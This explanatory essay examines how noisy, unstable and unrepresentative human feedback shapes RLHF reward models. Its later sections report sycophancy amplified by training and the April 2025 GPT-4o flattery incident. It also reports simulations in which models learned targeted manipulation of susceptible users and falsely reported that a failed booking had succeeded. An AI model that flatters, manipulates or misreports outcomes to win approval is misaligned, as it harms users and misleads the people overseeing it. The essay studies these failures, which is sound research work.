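Suppose people who judge carefully would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share e of the labels are flipped at random. The probability that a label favours A is then

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a non-expert would choose response A over B with probability p = 0.9 if they made no errors, and errors reverse their choice with probability e = 0.2. The observed probability of choosing A, p′, is then 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(p′/(1 − p′)), so the errors reduce the gap from 2.20 to 1.05. Errors multiply the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, so A keeps the higher reward as long as e is below one half.

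| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 16 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 68 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column approximates the factor by which a developer must multiply the number of labels to be equally sure that people prefer A. This factor grows with p′(1 − p′)/(p′ − ½)². A developer can therefore make up for random errors, at least up to a rate of about 30%, but only by collecting many more labels.

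Even if the order is right, the smaller gap means the model changes less in training, because shrunken rewards do less to offset the penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Errors can also distort the balance between topics. If people flip 10% of their labels on recipes and 30% on legal questions, equally strong preferences produce a gap of 1.52 for recipes and 0.66 for law, and training will change the model's answers about recipes more than its answers about law.

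Shared mistakes do something worse. Suppose answer A is correct and answer B contains a false statement but reads better. People who notice the false statement choose A 90% of the time, and people who miss it choose A only 30% of the time. If a share d of people notice it, the probability that a label favours A is

$$p' = 0.9d + 0.3(1-d) = 0.3 + 0.6d$$

This is above one half only if more than a third of people notice. If 57% notice, as Hosking and colleagues' figures allow for cautious answers, A wins 64% of the time and the gap is 0.58 in its favour. If only 9% notice, as the figures allow for assertive answers, A wins 35% of the time and the gap is 0.60 in favour of the false answer. More labels would then only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, as with the tidier-looking query. The 90% and 30% are invented, but with any similar numbers the preference would still reverse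 at some rate of noticing.

The average error rate can hide a type of comparison that people usually get wrong. Suppose they are right about 90% of ordinary pairs but only 35% of pairs that include a confident falsehood, and one pair in ten is of the second kind. They would then be right about 84.5% of pairs overall. That would look good to a developer, but the reward model would still learn to score confident falsehoods above correct answers.

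### What non-experts judge well

The same people who miss false facts can reliably judge much of what they can see for themselves. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers agreed closely on whether an answer had refused a request (0.94 on a measure similar to kappa), but less closely on whether it contained false facts (0.64). When the researchers inserted an answer to a different prompt, people gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time.

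On some questions, the user is the authority. If the shop owner can't follow an explanation of her query, it isn't clear enough for her, even if a database expert finds it clear. She also knows best whether she wanted a list or a chart, and whether three questions from the assistant were too many. The low agreement among experts on daily life and the arts probably reflects differences in taste more than mistakes, and there is little reason to count a non-expert's different taste as an error.

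It would make sense to ask the shop owner about clarity and usefulness and check the query some other way, but people don't fully separate such questions. The crowd workers who saw an answer to the wrong prompt also rated it as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgments. If the shop owner likes the explanation, she may therefore also report that the query is correct.

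## Do the answers record preferences that people hold, and whose?

Annotators answer some questions about values and taste, such as whether a request is harmful or a reply is too blunt. Nobody can check these answers against the facts, as they could if an annotator had missed a factual error, so developers treat them as a record of what people prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the answers often record something other than preferences, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine different people's answers.

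Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice between two responses probably reflects a stable preference when one is clearly better. Their argument concerns ambiguous and value-laden questions, where survey researchers and psychologists have found over sixty years that people's answers can mislead.

### Answers without settled opinions

Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, which suggested that many people had answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. A chatbot user with no opinion can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a paid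 annotator usually has to enter something.

Other people have relevant thoughts but no finished preference. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. This is one explanation for the preference reversals in his earlier work on gambling. The wording can also change which considerations come to mind, so people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. If the shop owner has just read a page of explanation she didn't need, she may sincerely say that the assistant should be brief. A day later, after a short answer has misled her, she may just as sincerely ask for more detail.

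A question can also measure different things in different people. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. A question about which response is more "helpful" may not, since one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Suppose one annotator prefers the SQL query with a long explanation and another prefers the bare query, which the owner can paste and run. Each would repeat their choice next month, so a developer might conclude that they have different values and train a personalised model for each, when a clearer question would have made them agree.

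### Sorting the answers

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four classes of answer, each of which calls for different treatment:

| Class | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Very different scores for the same content, with little in it to have a preference about | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment that the person put together on the spot | The score changes with the wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
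| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Similar scores at different times and under different wordings | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

To tell them apart, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a person's replies to several questions about the same value. For repeated questions on a 100-point scale, an annotator's consistency is

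$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{rep}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

Here X_rep is the set of repeated items, r_a(x,c₁) and r_a(x,c₂) are annotator a's two ratings of item x, and τ is the largest difference that counts as agreement, for example 15 points. The bracket equals 1 if the two ratings differ by at most τ and 0 otherwise. An annotator whose two ratings are within 15 points of each other on 14 of 20 repeated items scores 0.7.

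None of these checks would detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because her answers are consistent. To find her, a developer would have to interview annotators about how they read the question, or test whether people from different groups who answer the other questions alike answer that one differently.

### Repeated and reworded questions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

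Some people in PRISM happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases their scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person typed "Hello" and rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

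These cases show that some ratings mean very little, but not how many. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent cases, and the researchers did not classify repeats that received similar scores. The classes also depend heavily on the researchers' reading. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

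Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM shows people two answers from the same model, and short answers can be identical. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some people may not have moved it.

The paper's broader figure, that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, is less convincing because these pairs seem to include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs at the start of the detailed analysis, only 65 had identical answers.

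PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of annotators' ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version, which is hard to defend as a considered view. Differences on a pair about finding weaknesses in an app are easier to defend, because one prompt includes "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". An annotator could reasonably find the second more dangerous, and 22% rated the two more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

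### What happens when inconsistent annotators are left out

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. To identify these annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

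The numerator is the variance of annotator a's ratings within theme t. The denominator is the average variance of equally sized random groups of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The paper's appendix supports smaller effects than the headline. The 13.2 points are the difference in average harm ratings between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

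To get the majority verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers don't explain the 18.6%, which may come from adding the two counts (28 of 150 is 18.7%) or from using a smaller set of prompts. They also deliberately chose borderline cases, aiming to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels. Small panels will often reach different verdicts on such prompts, regardless of who is on them.

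A more serious problem is that the ratio can penalise careful judgment. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. One annotator rates them 90, 92, 95, 95 and 98, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 75 and 95. The variances are 7.6 and 926. If random groups of five prompts have an average variance of 900 for both annotators, their ratios are about 0.01 and 1.03. The first annotator looks almost perfectly consistent despite barely distinguishing between the prompts, while the second appears to have no preferences despite ranking them sensibly.

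This could explain much of the link that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and leniency (a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and average harm ratings). People who make exceptions within a theme will tend to have lower ratings and higher ratios than people who consider everything in it very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues instead treat the link as evidence that unstable judgments lower harm ratings.

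Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove a legitimate view. It would remove many of the people who think that borderline requests are often harmless, when the annotators were supposed to settle whether those requests are harmless. It probably wouldn't remove a particular demographic group, since age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that individual ratings reflect more than chance. They gave GPT-4.1 one annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict her ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If people had answered at random, their own earlier answers would not have helped. Part of the improvement may come from learning whether someone tends to give high or low ratings, so the result is weaker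 evidence that people have stable views about particular harms.

### Weak preferences and shared habits

An inconsistent annotator may also have a real but weak preference. If she would choose answer A over answer B on three days out of four, any single choice is unreliable, but the Bradley–Terry formula can represent her preference as a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible. They want to separate these choices from those that reflect no preference and from those that depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers.

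The harm done by annotators who have no preference depends on how they choose. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators have a preference, and 42 of those prefer A. If the other 40 pick at random, they only add noise, and A still wins by about 62 votes to 38. If those 40 all pick whichever answer comes first, and B comes first, A loses by 42 to 58. Showing each answer first half the time would restore A's lead. There is no equally simple fix if the 40 choose by length or confident tone, because those are properties of the answers themselves.

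Non-attitudes are therefore most dangerous when people without an opinion share a habit in how they answer. How often an annotator changes her answer to a repeated question doesn't show whether she has such a habit, so a developer would also need to compare her choices across different orders and wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on filtered data, and they call the effect of filtering on reward models an open question.

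### Who rates the answers

Stable preferences can still come from an unrepresentative group of people. To study this, Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, recruiting English speakers through Prolific and including samples designed to match the UK and US populations. The participants were born in 75 countries, but white, Western and educated people were still overrepresented.

Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something connected to their values and two on a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words to reduce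 the influence of length.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. The open model Zephyr did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

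The individual shifts are uncertain, because Kirk and colleagues report each model's largest rise and fall across many groups, and small groups give noisy rankings. Even random samples of 100 participants often ranked different models first among the top ten. People from different regions also asked about different subjects, which may explain part of a regional difference. But participants still differed when they had asked nearly the same thing, so subject doesn't explain everything.

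Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the whole American sample than groups of 100 people drawn from all of it. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to choose at least as well for the whole sample as the groups drawn from all of it, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

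No model satisfied a majority of people. The most popular one in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time, even though they compared it with at most three others.

In PluriHarms, people who used social media often or had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed them to interact, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. The prompts were bound to explain more because they ranged from harmless to extremely dangerous. A rater's traits can also still decide a borderline case, even if their average effect is small.

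### Who volunteers feedback

Paid participants have to answer, but ordinary users can choose whether to give feedback, and much less is known about which of them do. There are signs that they are unusual. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Kirk and colleagues point out that public collections of real conversations and ratings, such as Chatbot Arena and WildChat, come from narrow communities around the AI platform Hugging Face and lean towards coding and other practical tasks. Their own participants ranked the GPT models significantly lower than Chatbot Arena's users did. This may be because the people were different, but the conversation topics and incentives also differed.

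Frequent users would dominate the data even if everyone were equally willing to rate answers. Suppose a product has 10 people who each receive 300 answers a month and 90 people who each receive 10. If all of them rate 1% of their answers, the 10 frequent users supply 30 of the 39 ratings, or 77%. If frequent users are also more willing to rate, their share is even higher. The shop owner, who asks for a query every few weeks, would supply almost none of the ratings. PRISM reduces this problem by asking everyone for the same number of conversations.

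A developer could give each person equal weight, but this would still leave out people who haven't rated anything. Whether each person should count equally also depends on why the developer is collecting feedback.

### What annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment by deciding cases as the designers would if they had time. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can exercise authority, meaning that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

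Each role implies a different standard of quality:

| Role | Who should judge | What disagreement suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misunderstood the designers | Agreement with the designers' own answers |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong | Expertise and agreement between annotators |
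| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | Whether the sample reflects the community |
| Authority | A random and representative group | The public is divided | Whether the selection and voting are fair |

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers. They tested prospective annotators partly on agreement with the researchers' judgments, and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Coyne classifies this as extension, in which annotators extend the designers' own judgments.

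In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", without defining either term. They selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a few who did very poor work, but did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classifies this as evidence, although cost was clearly also a reason for the decision.

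An annotator with an unusual but carefully considered idea of harm is a poor annotator by OpenAI's standard, but removing her would waste information by Anthropic's. So the 59% agreement among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students would be worrying if they were all supposed to apply one company's policy, but much less so if they were supposed to show how opinions differ.

Neither project kept strictly to one role. OpenAI's screening test for sensitivity to different groups looks more like a search for people with independent knowledge. Anthropic had a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which may have brought the workers' judgments closer to the researchers'. Coyne also criticises OpenAI's instruction to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because it doesn't specify whose standard to apply. One annotator might follow what she takes to be company policy, another her own conscience,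 and a third what she thinks most people believe. They would then disagree in the same way as annotators who interpret "helpful" differently.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. People who know about medicine should judge whether a medicine's dose is correct. A sample of the community should judge whether a word is offensive, and the developer should keep the percentages, because the aim is to learn how opinion divides, even if the split is 60–40. A company can reasonably decide for itself whether its assistant should sound excited or neutral. For politically controversial questions, such as whether an assistant should take a position or decline to answer, Coyne favours giving a representative group the authority to decide. Using separate procedures would cost more than putting every question into one form, and someone would still have to decide how much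 each judgment should count when they conflict.

The raters' role also affects how a developer should treat unstable answers. Someone who answers identical questions differently is a poor guide to the designers' wishes or to the facts, so giving her answers less weight makes sense. Excluding her from a group with authority is harder to justify, since elections also count the votes of people who decide in the polling booth. PRISM's participants had no such authority, because no developer had agreed to follow their ratings, but their ratings are useful evidence about what different people like.

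A thumbs-up from the shop owner is also evidence, mainly of her own satisfaction. It gives her no authority over how the assistant treats other people, because users who click are not a random or representative group. If a company trained on such clicks and then announced that its users had decided how the assistant should behave, that would be what Coyne calls misattribution, because the company would still have decided whose clicks to collect and how to count them.

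## What happens to a model trained on its users' approval?

Training a model on thumbs-up clicks teaches it to get more of them. Users click thumbs-up for better answers, but they may also click it for praise, a warm goodbye or a false claim that a task is finished. Training reinforces any behavior that gets clicks, as it reinforced praise in the earlier example of plain and flattering answers.

The best-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user says or implies even when the user is wrong. If the shop owner asks "That's everyone, isn't it?", a sycophantic assistant says yes without checking for customers who have never ordered.

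### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point gives answer y to prompt x the probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

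Here π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training favours high rewards more strongly.

Now take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let p be the probability that the model agrees before training. Training changes that probability by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

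where m_agree is the average of e^{βr} over the answers that agree with the user, and m_correct is the same average over the answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common whenever m_agree is larger than m_correct.

Suppose the assistant agrees with the shop owner's false belief 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores one point higher than every correction. Training raises agreement to 40% with β at 1 and to 65% with β at 2. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% with β at 2, so the risk is greatest on questions where models already give both answers some of the time.

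Strong training can also reverse the effect of weak training. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is charming enough to score 4. Corrections score higher on average, so with β at 0.1 agreement falls from 20% to 19%. With β at 2 it rises to 91%, because the model now mostly gives the charming answers. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would miss this increase.

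The extra reward for agreement comes from people's choices. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits those choices, the gap between the average rewards for agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Near-unanimous choices weigh heavily in this average. If agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring, they win 54% overall. Yet the average log-odds are about −0.1, so corrections get a slightly higher average reward. Non-experts will probably produce fewer near-unanimous rejections of agreeing answers, because they miss more mistakes.

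A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may find such an answer kinder, or may share the user's mistake. The second explanation applies especially to end users, who rate answers to their own questions. An annotator might doubt that the shop owner's list is complete, but the owner already believes it is. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect feedback from the person who wrote the prompt to produce more sycophantic models than feedback from someone else, though they haven't tested this.

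They did test several public reward models. They took factual questions and added a wrong guess by the user, or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model then wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make an assistant more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. It is unknown how often this would happen with a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

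### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

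OpenAI published two explanations that week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and identifies more causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

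OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part, and that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made the effects worse in some cases. OpenAI published no test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

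Adding a new reward can weaken an existing one, even if the existing one doesn't change. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, a flattering answer loses 0.7 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the same answer gains 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a moderate change in the weights could produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

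Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, found it interesting that OpenAI had never added a reward based on thumbs ratings before. He called any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubts anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. But OpenAI wrote in its first account that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles, so the update may mainly have changed how it used these ratings.

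OpenAI had tested the model before release. It did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. Users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small group given the new version with that of other users. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

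The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win clicks by flattering users would pass such a test more easily than an honest one.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several personalities. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to add an early testing phase for volunteers, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the second, it still described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Measuring satisfaction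 over a longer period would help with mistakes that users eventually discover, such as a discount code that never reached Anna, but not with those they never notice.

### Habits other than flattery

Meta found that clicks can reward many things besides flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. The main reward came from a preference model based on trained annotators' comparisons. The researchers also trained smaller models to predict what users would do after each answer, such as click thumbs-up, react with a heart or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

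In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued chatting correlated highly with the annotators' reward model. Nie and colleagues still decided that they were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

| What happens in conversations | What training could encourage |
|---|---|
| Users ignore the thumbs when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and click once they get a concrete answer | Long answers in place of questions |
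| Users click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and good-nights are common | Flattery and farewells |
| Approval rates differ between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images | High scores for popular activities, whatever the quality of the answer |
| Users are already pleased or annoyed by earlier turns | Credit or blame for the wrong answer |

The paper doesn't report how large these biases are. The first would hurt the shop owner. The most useful thing the assistant could do is ask, "Should the list include people who have never ordered?", but she would probably answer the question without rating it. She might give a thumbs-up to a faulty query that arrived immediately.

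Version 12 of the Meta model was over-optimized for a learned reward. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta gave the new version to real users for a week, the number of people engaging hardly changed (+0.05%) and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis.

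Nie and colleagues cite this failure as a reason not to train directly on predicted clicks, but they don't say which user signals, if any, version 12 was trained on. The failure is therefore better evidence against over-optimising a reward model than against training on thumbs ratings. Meta's rule has since been to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

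Meta now uses predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only to help rank candidate answers. A model writes several answers to a real prompt, and the next version is trained on the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. This limits the damage because picking the best of N answers can make any answer at most N times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit and keeps searching for answers with higher scores. Ranking doesn't remove the biases, though, and they could still build up over many versions.

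Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in the number of people engaging and up to 19.4% in how much they engaged. Little of the increase can be attributed to users' clicks, because annotators supplied the main reward and new features such as image generation also helped. Engagement is also a questionable measure of whether people benefited, since a character that made it hard to say goodbye might increase it.

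A model can develop bad habits that don't come from what people reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of the conversations in its prompts and then exaggerating it.

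### Susceptible users and polite ones

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before the GPT-4o incident. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on these ratings using KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

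In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When these users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then had only some users reward encouragement. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

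A model earns the most approval by treating the two groups differently, because most users would disapprove of the harmful advice. This also makes the problem hard to detect, since 98% of conversations look normal. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

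The simulation made susceptible users easy to identify because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions implied independence. Real people give weaker clues and rarely rate responses. The experiment shows that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often this would happen in a real product. OpenAI's accounts of the 2025 update describe no such targeting.

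Ordinary politeness can also corrupt the training data. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models learned each night from the tasks they had attempted that day. The paper is a single-author preprint that used simulated users and models with only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, so its exact rates are weak evidence about large products. Its strength is the length of its 127 runs, which lasted between 14 days and a year.

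In most runs, the model worked in a simulated online shop, where it had to find and buy what a user asked for. A judge decided which attempts the model should learn from. In some runs the judge had access to the true outcome, and in others a separate small model read the user's reaction. Kongsilp built three versions of this reader. The first simulated users reacted plainly to the result. Later ones were more like real people, who may thank an assistant for trying, reply vaguely or leave without comment.

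| Source of the lessons | Users' reactions | Average score after 14 days (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | Plain | 14 |
| The model's own judgment | Plain | 27 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 |
| First reader | Plain | 40 |
| Second reader | Realistic | 23 |
| Third reader | Realistic | 45 |
| The true outcome | Plain or realistic | 62 to 63 |

The second reader's average combines two very different outcomes. Two of its five runs scored 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from one to three cases in which the user politely gave up. In one case, the model had bought nothing, and the reader gave the highest possible score to the user's reply, which began "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!"

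A few mistakes did so much damage because the models had little else to learn from. With any of the three readers, a model had at most six lessons on its first night. Each step of an attempt also counted as a separate example, so a failed attempt of 15 steps could outweigh several successful purchases of three or four steps each. Even when Kongsilp gave every attempt equal weight, two of five runs collapsed.

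Collapse here means that the model stopped buying things. It bought something in 19% of test tasks before any training, and in 4% after a collapse. In the successful runs, the model had mostly learned to complete a purchase. A large model that trains on thousands of ratings at once would probably not collapse because of a few misread thank-yous, but if many users are polite when the model fails, these errors bias its training.

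The third reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. This wasn't an independent test, because Kongsilp designed the third reader after seeing the second one fail and included an almost identical give-up in its labelling guide. Four of the five runs with the third reader scored 53 to 60 after 14 days, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They took in only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more for runs that used the true outcome. It is unclear whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

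### Users who cannot see the outcome

Users' reactions can't reveal information that the users never had. In one setting studied by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error. During training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by questioning the weather in New York.

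Anyone who can't see the booking system would have the same difficulty as the users in that simulation, and would give a thumbs-up that was sincere at the time. In the study of models trained to win approval, paid evaluators also accepted many wrong answers, even though they had the source text or could run the code.

Kongsilp shows that a model can learn from such failures even without any intent to deceive. The model in these runs handled customer-service requests about flights and shop orders. The simulated customer saw the conversation but not the company's database, where the model had to make the changes. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model failed to do so, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

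The third reader correctly interpreted these reactions as signs that the customers were satisfied, but 80% of the attempts it selected as lessons were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on all test tasks had dropped from 23% to 4%.

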